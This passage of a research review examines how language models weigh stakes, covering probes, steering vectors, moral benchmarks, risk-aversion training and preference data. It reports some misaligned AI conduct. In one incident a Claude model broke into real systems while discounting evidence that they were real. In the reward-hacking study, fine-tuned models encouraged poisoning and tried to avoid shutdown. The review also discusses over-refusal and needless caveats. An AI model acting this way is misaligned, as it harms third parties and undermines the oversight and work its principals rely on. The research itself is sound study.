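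The models responded even more strangely to a line in each player's prompt that described it as cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish, Gemini by 46 percentage points. At the eight larger scales, Gemini cooperated 22 points more when described as cooperative, and Claude reversed in the same way. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when described as selfish at every scale.

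Han and colleagues list four possible causes, which may overlap. Parts of the prompt, such as the story about a criminal interrogation, stayed the same as the penalties grew. Models may process decimals like 0.02 differently from whole numbers. Post-training differs between companies. Models may also have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. The experiment can't separate these causes, though the sudden change around 1 makes the decimals a strong candidate. Writing the same small penalty as both £0.02 and 2 pence could test this.

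In a test of stakes, two prompts that differ only in a number can produce a large gap in behaviour that the stakes didn't cause. If one version of a task puts £0.50 at risk and the other £500, a change in behaviour may be due as much to the decimal point as to the amount of money. Averaging across models can hide this problem. Grok's cooperation rate varied by 64 percentage points, but the combined rate for the five models varied by only 15 because opposite changes partly cancelled out.

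### Lives in text and in pictures

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of lives at stake instead of money. They used nine dilemmas in which acting would sacrifice some people to save others, and changed the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1. Six models that can read both text and images saw each dilemma as a short written description, as a rendered picture containing that description, and as a caption that the model had first written for the picture.

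In text, most models became more willing to act as the number of people saved for each one killed rose. Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would kill ten people for each one saved, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten for each one killed. With the picture, it acted 30% to 35% of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6 34B acted about 10% of the time in text and almost always with the picture, even when acting would kill far more people than it saved.

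Misreading the pictures is an unlikely cause, since the models could copy out the text in them with over 95% similarity. The extra detail is also a poor explanation, because captions gave much the same curves as the short text. The same information influenced the models' decisions only when it came as words, so these models could recognise the stakes without acting on them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept more of its sensitivity to numbers than the other models did when choices included pictures, and Qwen3-VL 32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B. The models tested are well behind the current frontier, so the collapse may be largely absent from newer ones.

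A flat curve can be reasonable in these dilemmas, because many thoughtful people believe it is wrong to kill one person to save ten, and they may refuse at every ratio. It is more troubling that the same model answered the same dilemma differently depending on whether it was presented in words or in a picture. Yang and colleagues also varied only the ratio, so a model could pass their test by responding to proportions and ignoring totals, like the students who preferred to send help to smaller refugee camps. A further test would keep the ratio at 10:1 and raise the number of people from eleven to eleven thousand.

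### One scale for a parrot and a law

Most of what a model has to weigh has no quantity attached, unlike money or lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models, which put such outcomes on a single scale, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

The method can place two outcomes on the scale without comparing them directly. Suppose a model picks a library over a parrot 84% of the time and a hospital over the library 84% of the time. If the variances for each pair add up to 1, both gaps are 1 unit, so the hospital is 2 units above the parrot and the model should pick it over the parrot about 98% of the time. When such predictions hold for choices left out of the fit, the model's answers follow at least some common order. These predictions mostly held for larger models. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B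 to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest.

This is good evidence that the models rank the options consistently, but when a model makes the same choice every time, its choices are little help in measuring how much more it values one option than another. Larger models' choices vary less, so this difference in value may be hardest to measure in the models whose preferences look most coherent. The researchers also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

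The exchange rates between lives in different countries depend on these distances and on the logarithmic curve that the researchers chose. The curve builds in diminishing sensitivity, because going from 10 lives to 100 raises it by the same amount as going from 100 to 1,000.

Taken literally, that has strange consequences. Since larger models valued a lottery at roughly the average utility of its outcomes, one with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between two options:

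- saving 100 people for certain
- a coin toss between saving 1 person and saving 10,000

The coin toss saves about 5,000 people on average. Someone who turned it down to save 101 would show the same kind of numbness to large numbers that psychologists found in people. But the curve may only describe how reliably the models picked the larger number, not how much they valued each life.

The wording of the questions also didn't make the outcomes mutually exclusive, and GPT-4o valued the lives equally once it had a neutral option. The exchange rates are therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if lives depended on its choice.

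The closest evidence from gambles points away from a logarithmic curve, at least in some newer models. In the medical scenario by Mikaelson and colleagues, one treatment gave patients a fixed number of extra years. The other gave half of them 15 years and the other half 2, an average of 8.5. Under logarithmic utility, the second treatment would be worth only about 5.5 certain years, 36% below the average. The choices of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash implied a value much closer to the average. As with the gambles over money, it is unclear whether the models valued every year of life equally or whether 8.5 was just the obvious number to calculate.

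## How models treat serious and trivial requests

Most requests describe a situation without quantifying the stakes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models are fairly good at recognising serious situations from such descriptions but much less reliable at responding in proportion.

### Reading stakes from inside a model

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to tell whether a conversation was high-stakes, meaning that the model's output could lead to significant harm. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model from Meta.

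GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Particular words in its first attempts revealed the stakes, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, styles and languages. One low-stakes example is a furious rant about where to have dinner. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded examples rated between 4 and 7.

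They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including doctors' notes and Anthropic's preference data. On average, the best probes scored a high-stakes text higher than a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time (a measure called AUROC). Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to judge the stakes worked even better but took far more computation.

Flagging single conversations is harder than ranking pairs. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag 99 others.

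The probe wrongly flagged a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes could lower the score of a dangerous request, and so could a trivial request in the same prompt, as when a user asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

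The 91% also comes from a fairly easy test. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. The researchers again removed the ambiguous cases. The probe separates only two classes, so the result doesn't show whether the activations also distinguish a sprained wrist from a heart attack. The probe also classifies whole conversations, so it can't measure how much the available answers differ.

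Still, Llama 3.3 70B has been through preference training, and its activations distinguish serious conversations from trivial ones. Training on wins and losses evidently didn't erase that distinction, but it may have weakened it. Only a comparison with a base model could show whether it did.

Whether a model recognizes a serious problem may also depend on how plainly the prompt presents it. MINT's review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues. On standard ethical vignettes, language models generally outperformed people without expertise. When the researchers mixed the morally relevant details with irrelevant ones and avoided loaded wording, several models did significantly worse than people. So a user who mentions a tight chest in the middle of a long message about digging the garden may be at more risk than one who asks about it directly.

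### Steering a model towards caution

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably also detect whether the chest-pain message ends with a full stop, which shouldn't affect the advice. To test whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers can change the activations that encode it and see whether the answers change.

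Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, tried this with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts through it, averaged the activations $h$ at a middle layer for each group and took the difference:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{high}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{low}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

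The vector $v$ points from low stakes to high stakes. While the model answered a new prompt, the researchers replaced $h$ with $h'$, using values of $\alpha$ up to 1.5 in either direction. Adding the vector on low-stakes prompts made the answers more hesitant, with more disclaimers and words such as "carefully". Subtracting it on high-stakes prompts made the answers more confident and directive. Larger values of $\alpha$ had larger effects.

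If this finding holds up, the model uses something like a representation of stakes when it chooses its tone, but the evidence is thin. Cahyono and Subramanian describe the changes without counting them, and their printed examples don't match the prompts. In one, the user asks whether to take a walk or do some stretching, and the steered answer is about buying a laptop. Their high-stakes prompts also came from a set of questions about break-ups, careers, children, moving abroad and investments, so the vector may represent "personal life decision" as much as "high stakes". A better test would match the high-stakes and low-stakes prompts by topic and compare the vector's effects with those of a random vector of the same length.

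When the stakes are high, a firm answer can be better than a hesitant one. For example, someone who may be having a heart attack needs a short, firm instruction. In another part of the same study, GPT-4o graded five models' advice on 100 life decisions and treated prescribing a single course of action as unsafe. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the lowest score, 90%, partly because it told users to leave clearly abusive relationships. Cahyono and Subramanian acknowledge that the score reflects a different philosophy of advice rather than a tendency to cause harm.

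The models in that study also asked more questions as the cases became less clear-cut. This seemingly sensible caution depended on how ambiguous a case was, not on how much was at stake. Some of the clearest cases, such as those involving a violent partner, were also among the most dangerous.

### What moral benchmarks measure

Most moral benchmarks never change the stakes while keeping the rest of the case the same, which limits their use as evidence of how models value what is at stake.

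*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The benchmark scores a model's reasoning without requiring a particular verdict, since many of the dilemmas have more than one defensible answer.

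The dilemmas vary widely in seriousness. In one, a user wonders whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. But these two dilemmas differ in almost every other way too. In the everyday dilemmas the model mostly advises a person, while in the graver ones it acts on its own. The weights also only compare criteria within a dilemma. Each dilemma has the same maximum score and counts once in the average, so the benchmark treats trivial and serious dilemmas as equally important, which is what critics object to in preference data.

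One of its categories does come close to measuring a sense of proportion, because it covers how well a model weighs conflicting considerations. In the results table, the 14 models met 48% of these criteria on average, compared with 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice. (The paper's text gives lower averages of 41.5% and 77.5%.) The low figure may partly reflect how much reasoning was visible, because developers of closed models often release only summaries of it, which can leave out steps the model took.

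*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) varied how prompts described moral dilemmas while keeping the outcomes the same. Each dilemma was about whether to break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, one added vivid suffering such as "terrified screams", and one replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

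Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted by 12 points when the case involved family, 11 when it described suffering and 8 when it spelled out the benefit. The average model's answers shifted most for the stated benefit, then for suffering, and least for family. Models whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift as people did.

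The version with the screams is the most useful here because the screams make the scene more distressing without changing how many hostages will die. A model that changes its answer has responded to vividness rather than stakes. The other two versions are harder to interpret, since a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life" may add information the model hadn't inferred, and a threat to someone's family arguably does raise the stakes for that person.

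MINT, a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether models respond to stakes. It reports that 20 models strongly preferred some values to others, such as truth to loyalty, and kept these preferences even when the researchers specified bad consequences. That could be insensitivity to stakes or a principled refusal to let consequences decide. But the best models gave the same answer to only 60–80% of dilemmas after rewording, which makes principle a less convincing explanation.

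### The same duty at low and high stakes

In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) wrote matched cases about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, and compared what models would do when the stakes were low and when they were high.

To decide which answers were appropriate, the researchers collected 24 professional codes and official standards and worked out what each profession requires. Doctors, for example, have to be open with patients about errors, and to keep patients' information private unless there is a risk of serious harm. The low-stakes and high-stakes versions of a case always fall on the same side of any threshold like this risk of serious harm, so the appropriate action is the same in both. In an invented example, a doctor has either mislaid a routine blood sample or given a drug that damaged the patient's kidneys,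 and should tell the patient in both cases.

Twelve models each answered 144 scenarios ten times. Three of those models then graded every answer, including their own, against the professional standard, without being told which model had written it. They gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match, and each answer's score was the median of its three grades.

Models acted appropriately 93.7% of the time at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. Other changes to the prompts, such as naming the profession or making the model an adviser instead of the decision-maker, made a difference of only about one point. Some of the individual results are extreme:

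| Model and duty | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, medical honesty | 8.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, legal honesty | 19.7% | 100% |
| Command A, medical honesty | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| Command A, medical confidentiality | 96.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, medical confidentiality | 92.5% | 30.0% |

On medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain both patterns by models' tendency to disclose more as a situation becomes graver. This improves their scores when the duty is to tell a patient the truth and lowers them when it is to keep a secret. Similarly, in national security cases that concerned duties to a person, appropriateness rose from 56% to 93% for honesty and fell from 96% to 81% for confidentiality as the stakes rose.

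The overall averages depend on the mix of cases, so they don't show that models behave better when more is at stake. A set with more secrets to keep would have a smaller gap or even a reversed one. The effect is also uneven, with a gap of 20 points or less in 101 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value.

The appropriate action in this test is the same whatever the stakes, so the ideal gap is zero and any response to stakes counts as an error. But a model that had learned to treat everything alike would also have no gap. These models do react to stakes, sometimes strongly, but they often fail to recognize when stakes should make a difference. Judged only by its consequences, withholding news of a trivial slip makes some sense because the patient loses little by not knowing, but the professional rule is stricter.

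The grading is weak because the graders agreed only moderately. The 78-point gap for keeping state secrets disappears when GPT-5.6 Luna is the only grader, though the overall gap stays between 9 and 11 points with any one of the three graders. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the cases or the expected answers.

The instructions also told models not to refuse or hand the decision back. That makes answers easier to grade but discourages some of the best responses when stakes are high, such as asking the user to decide or waiting for approval. Another limitation is that the models only described what they would do.

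### When a model discounts the stakes

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions were to break into fictional systems in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

Attacking a system has much higher stakes if the system is real. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real. Separate copies of the model mostly classified the same evidence as real when shown it piece by piece, which suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly but hardly ever did so while working on the task.

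Anthropic then replayed parts of the task with clearer signs that the systems were real. These signs of higher stakes led the model to voice more concern about possible harm, but it continued much as before. It abandoned its approach only when told unambiguously that it had reached the real internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

The model's tendency to keep going during a long task seems to be part of the explanation. A reminder of which systems were in bounds usually stopped the model if it was the last thing in the context, but often failed once the model had taken a few more steps. Most of the studies above used short test prompts, which would not reveal this effect.

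The assessment does not link the behaviour to mixed-stakes data. Anthropic searched its training for a cause and found no single one. It found that adding training tasks designed to improve alignment reduced this kind of biased reasoning. Two newer models also took harmful actions much less often in a simulated version of the scenario, though still at a worrying rate. The models had been told at the start that nothing was real, which is a stronger reason to discount the stakes than most users would give them.

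### Solemn words and needless caution

A model can also make a decision sound more serious than it is. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) gave three kinds of choice to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B. Each model went through the choices 15 times and rated their difficulty.

| Kind of choice | Example | Average difficulty | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moral value against money | Worker safety or higher production | 2.30 | The moral value every time |
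| Two ordinary goods | Higher pay or a shorter commute | 4.93 | Undecided in 52% of trials |
| Two moral values | Worker safety or less pollution | 4.69 | The same option in 87% of trials |

People split roughly evenly on such choices between two moral values. The models called these choices hard, but nearly all of the models chose to protect people from immediate danger. According to the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, the press release for the 2026 journal version, the researchers see this as a performance of moral anguish.

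That seems too harsh, because a surgeon may find it hard to decide on an amputation and still decide the same way in every similar case. Running one model fifteen times is also more like asking one person fifteen times than asking fifteen people, so uniform answers are less surprising than they look. The study compares kinds of values but doesn't vary the stakes within each kind, so it can't show whether worse pollution would have changed the models' answers.

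People find a conflict between two moral values harder than a choice between two ordinary goods, but the models rated the two about equally difficult. Claude 3.7 Sonnet even rated the ordinary choices as clearly harder, at 5.61 against 4.60. GPT-4o followed the human order in 13 of its 15 trials, so not all models show this pattern. The ratings are weak evidence that models overstate the importance of trivial matters, because a choice between two about equally good jobs can be hard even when picking at random would be safe.

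Over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request, is a more practical form of needless caution. It doesn't always come from an inflated sense of stakes. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program has probably misinterpreted the word "kill", much as the probe misinterpreted "emergency". A model that adds a note on the harms of piracy to a pirate joke has interpreted the request correctly but overestimated its seriousness. To tell these errors apart, a test needs trivial requests without alarming words, and it should count unnecessary warnings as well as refusals.

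In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, and how many people it would affect. It also treats needless caveats and refusals over unlikely harms as failures. For work Claude does on its own, Anthropic advises special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Claude Mythos 5 fell far short of this standard when it continued despite signs that its targets were real.

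Under principles of this kind, the model must judge what is proportionate in each case, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that good average behaviour doesn't prove a model can do that. The two Claude models they tested were among the best overall, but they come from the same developer and share much besides written principles, so it's hard to tell from this result whether the principles helped. Telling a model only to take severe harms more seriously could even make the confidentiality errors worse, since the models that broke patients' confidence did so when the situation looked grave.

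## What training on low-stakes and mixed-stakes data does

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the share of trivial and serious comparisons in preference data and keeps everything else the same. The evidence about cause is therefore indirect and comes from experiments that changed something related, such as the size of the sums in the training data or the values that training promoted.

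*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) is one of two studies of ordinary preference data that come fairly close to testing the effect of stakes. It used DPO to train two base models on either 2,000 pairs in which both answers were good or 2,000 in which both were bad. For each model, the choice of set changed the length-adjusted win rate on a chat test by less than 1 percentage point. The sets differed in answer quality, but a test of stakes could use the same design, with equal amounts of data that differ only in stakes.

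*DCRM* (2025) compared the features that separated chosen answers from rejected ones with how models' answers changed after training. In general, the models picked up each feature in proportion to how common it was in the training data. A model trained mostly on trivial prompts should therefore learn mainly the features preferred on trivial prompts, such as a light tone. The study didn't sort prompts by stakes, so it doesn't show whether such a model would also use that tone with someone who has chest pain.

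### Small gambles in training, enormous ones in the test

The clearest evidence on how low-stakes training affects high-stakes choices comes from research on risk attitudes. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AIs risk-averse as a safeguard. An AI with bad aims might then accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. In practice, developers can train only on small gambles, so the proposal depends on whether the caution carries over to enormous gambles.

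The researchers who tested this chose a particular form of caution, constant absolute risk aversion. The utility of gaining $x$ dollars is

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more caution. "Constant" means that the agent makes the same choices however much money it already has. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $100 or nothing is

$$-100 \ln\left(0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5\right) \approx \$38$$

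The agent therefore prefers a certain $40 to the gamble, although the gamble pays $50 on average. It would still take some risks, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5, but it quickly becomes more risk-averse as the prize grows.

| Prize on a coin toss | Average payout | Certainty equivalent | Premium as a share of the payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.88 | 2% |
| $100 | $50 | $38 | 24% |
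| $1,000 | $500 | $69 | 86% |
| $1 million | $500,000 | $69 | over 99% |

This agent values a coin toss at no more than about $69, however large the prize, so it is cheap to pay off. Few people would want to be this cautious, so the target is a safety measure rather than a model of good judgement about stakes.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on their benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, first with prizes of up to $10 million and then with quantities of resources far beyond anything that exists. Each test question had a "Cooperate" option with a better chance of a moderate payoff and a "Rebel" option with a smaller chance of a much larger one.

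| Training on small gambles | Cooperate, at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, much like the experiment on hesitant answers described earlier. The researchers found similar effects in smaller and larger versions of the model and in two other model families. They consider the results encouraging but too inconsistent to serve as a safeguard, since even the best models chose to rebel about a third of the time.

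They also trained a reward model, which scored risk-averse reasoning above both risk-neutral and overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing one, so this score doesn't show that a model tuned on those rewards would act as cautiously.

Low-stakes training clearly can change high-stakes choices, but the models may not have learned anything about stakes. The supervised examples worked through the utility formula step by step, and a model that has learned to apply a formula to $100 can apply it to $10 million.

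A still simpler rule would often work too. One test question offers these two gambles:

- a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000
- a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000

With $\alpha = 0.01$, any gain above a few hundred dollars has almost the same utility, so only the chance of the loss matters and the first gamble is correct. A model could get this right by ignoring the amounts and always choosing the option that is less likely to go badly.

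### A written character instead of worked answers

In a September 2026 follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried the same training on four newer models and compared it with another method. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of the model, the teacher, had a description in its prompt. Another copy, the student, answered questions without seeing the description, and training moved its answers towards what the teacher would have written.

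The questions were 960 open-ended situations on 16 subjects, with stakes ranging from trivial to enormous. In one, a person wonders whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise, and in another, someone has to divide a $1 billion research budget. None of the situations looked like the menus of gambles in the benchmark.

The table gives the average rate of choosing Cooperate on medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last column shows the best of 12 descriptions for each model.

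| Model | Untrained | Supervised | Supervised, with ties | DPO | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% | 69% | 52% | 47% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 66% | 59% | 11% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% | 19% | 16% | 43% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 47% | 89% | 13% | 91% |

DPO left three of the four models within 3 points of where they started. The same recipe had raised Qwen3 8B to 52%, so the effect of low-stakes preference data seems to depend heavily on the model. Each of these figures for DPO and supervised training comes from a single run, so it is hard to say how much is due to chance.

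Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by placing the choice inside a longer piece of work or giving the probabilities only in words. The trained character carried over to these formats much better than the other methods on the two Qwen models, scoring 90% and 95% while the others scored 46% to 57%. On the two Gemma models, it scored 77% and 75%, behind supervised training with ties, which scored 83% on both. Plain supervised training scored 85% on the smaller Gemma but only 63% on the larger.

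A model with a high Cooperate rate can also have an inflated sense of risk. The researchers wrote 64 questions in which the gamble was the right choice even for a risk-averse agent. The untrained Gemma 4 31B took the gamble every time, but the character-trained version that scored 91% in the table above declined it every time. When asked how much of a budget to put into a gamble, that version always chose zero. It had become more cautious everywhere, even where, under the description, it should not have been.

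In the tests with other goods, supervised training on small sums of money made Gemma 4 12B choose the cautious option more often when lives were at stake, from 16% of the time to 52%. The benchmark counts this as success. But someone who values every life equally should usually pick the option that saves the most people on average, and the cautious option often saves fewer. So a rule that is harmless for $100 can carry over to a decision where following it means more people die. This is close to the distortion that critics of mixed-stakes data fear, except that the researchers taught this rule deliberately.

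In one control run, they trained each model on an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection. This raised Gemma 4 12B's average Cooperate rate from 10% to 22%, although the character's description didn't mention risk or money. The change was smaller in the other three models. So in any study of this kind, a shift in risk preferences after training doesn't show that the content of the training data caused it.

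Neither study isolates the effect of mixing. Zhang and colleagues trained only on small gambles. Dhoot and colleagues used situations with varied stakes, but they didn't record the stakes of each, and character training differed from DPO in nearly every other way. It involved no comparisons between answers, and the models wrote 24 to 31 million tokens (pieces of words) during training, while DPO used 600 pairs.

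Researchers could extend the study with little extra work by rating the 960 situations by stakes and training one student model on the trivial ones, another on the serious ones and a third on a mixture. This would test the effect of mixing stakes in training data, though still not in preference data.

### What alignment tuning does to risk preferences

Ordinary tuning for good behaviour may make a model risk-averse, even though developers don't usually intend it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They found that a 10% rise in a model's score for ethical answers was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk.

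The largest changes were in Mistral 7B, which started with the weakest safety training. In one task, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the amount bet and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times that amount. Repeating the task with $100 showed how the model responded to larger sums.

| Mistral 7B | Average bet out of $10 | Average bet out of $100 |
|---|---|---|
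| Before tuning | $5.65 | $58.75 |
| After tuning on all three values | $1.05 | $0 |

Before tuning, the model bet nearly the same share of each sum. After tuning, it bet a tenth of the smaller sum and none of the larger one, so in a sense it became more sensitive to stakes. But the change is hard to defend, because the gamble is favourable on average and $100 is a small amount for most adults. Even the very cautious agent from RiskAverseOOD would bet about $6 from either sum, since its absolute risk aversion is constant.

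Larger sums had the opposite effect in another task, where the model divided money between shares and government bonds. Both the original and the tuned version put a larger proportion into shares when they had ten or a hundred times as much money to invest. The tuned model put less into shares than the original did, with an average score of 3.49 out of 10 instead of 5.84. The tuning made Mistral more cautious in both tasks, but it didn't produce a consistent response to larger sums.

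The caution was also hard to remove. When the researchers told both models to be risk-loving, the original model bet an average of $8.16 out of $10, while the fully tuned model still bet nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned separate copies of Mistral on the harmless, helpful and honest examples. When asked about its attitude to risk, the original model gave mixed answers, while every tuned copy always described itself as risk-averse. Only the harmless set is described as including requests for dangerous instructions, such as how to make a bomb, but the copies tuned on the other two sets were risk-averse too, so this caution doesn't seem to require training on grave subjects. This is the closest the study comes to comparing kinds of subject matter, but the three sets differ in much more than stakes and contain only about 60 examples each.

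It is also uncertain how much of the shift came from the values themselves. Tuning left most of the models' measured abilities about the same, but Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%. The mineral collector's effect on Gemma is another reason for a control group tuned on an equal number of neutral examples.

Across the 50 models in the first part of the study, those with better safety rankings tended to be more risk-averse, but the link was weak. Safety ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation in risk aversion on the two tasks for which the paper gives figures in its main text.

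### What a model can learn from choices between lotteries

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions. On a standard questionnaire about financial risk, the post-trained versions were slightly more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 27.8 to 25.6 after post-training, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 26.9 to 22.7. All four scores are in the "average" range for people.

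Post-training had a larger effect on how consistent the models' choices were. The researchers asked each model to choose between pairs of lotteries and fitted many kinds of utility function to the answers. The best function predicted 70% of the base Llama's choices and 94% of the post-trained version's, compared with 75% and 83% for Qwen. Both models' choices therefore became easier to predict after post-training, whereas one would expect them to become harder to predict if post-training on mixed data scrambled a model's sense of how much sums of money matter.

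That is only modest evidence against distortion. A model can be consistent and still weigh things wrongly, and post-training includes much besides preference data. The paper also reports that "RLHF-aligned" models fit utility functions poorly. But the models it labels this way are a mathematics model and a reasoning model, so we can learn little from this result about ordinary preference training.

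The researchers then used DPO to teach models a chosen attitude to risk. They simulated a decision-maker with a particular utility function, had it choose between pairs of lotteries, and trained the models on those choices. As in other ordinal preference data, each label showed only which option was preferred, not how strongly. The post-trained Llama still matched the choices of a decision-maker with logarithmic utility 92% of the time. The true utility function predicts only 94% of them, because the simulated choices include some randomness.

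Choices between lotteries are an exception to the argument that wins can't show how much better one option is than another. Each choice sets a bigger prize against a better chance of winning, so many such choices together show how much more one prize is worth than another. The pirate and chest-pain pairs contain no such trade-off. Developers could add some, for instance by asking annotators whether they would accept a slightly higher risk of one bad answer to avoid another.

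Training on money gambles, however, seems to have changed mainly how the models treat money. On a questionnaire covering five areas of life, the trained models differed most in their willingness to take financial risks, and much less in health and safety, ethics, recreation and social life. If the effects of training on trivial preferences are equally confined to their own subject, jokes in the training data should have little effect on answers about chest pain.

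### When trivial training affects serious conduct

In other experiments, the effects of training spread much further. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four models on more than a thousand harmless examples of cheating on short, low-stakes tasks. The examples exploited flaws in how a grader scored work such as poems and simple computer functions. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 also behaved badly in unrelated settings. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

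The model evidently carried what it learned from low-stakes data into higher-stakes situations. One explanation is that it learned what kind of character it was, and a character who cheats on poems may also be dishonest about larger things. Dhoot and colleagues saw a milder effect of this sort. On all four models, their risk-averse characters became more inclined to take an immediate reward over a better one later, although they weren't trained to do that.

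These results make it less safe to assume that trivial comparisons affect only trivial answers, but such spread is different from a confusion about stakes. The cheating examples taught bad conduct, whereas an ordinary comparison between two pirate jokes teaches a harmless preference for the funnier one. The effect also occurred without mixing, since all the training tasks were low-stakes. The danger in mixed-stakes data would come from habits that are rewarded on trivial prompts but harmful on serious ones, such as leaving out a warning or skipping a check.

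A fault in a tuned model may also come from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped tuning datasets between pretrained models and measured the models' cognitive biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only tuning data. This fits the flat ratings of money that a base model gave before any preference training. It fits less well with the bias towards inaction that appeared in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the base model. Some biases probably come from pretraining and others from tuning, so each has to be traced separately.

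Pretraining can also teach a model to behave well when a lot is at stake. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Adding synthetic documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations reduced the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. A model can therefore start preference training with useful habits for serious situations, but it's an open question whether those habits weaken when trivial and serious choices count equally.

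### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same model on different mixtures of trivial and serious pairs and measure its sensitivity to stakes after each run. It should measure the base model first, because a model that already treats everything alike has no sense of stakes to lose. All the runs should then start from the same supervised fine-tuned model, measured again before preference training, so that any later change must come from the preference data.

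The mixtures could look like this:

| Preference data | Serious pairs | Trivial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial only | 0 | 20,000 |
| 1% serious | 200 | 19,800 |
| 10% serious | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Half and half | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious only | 20,000 | 0 |
| Small serious only | 2,000 | 0 |

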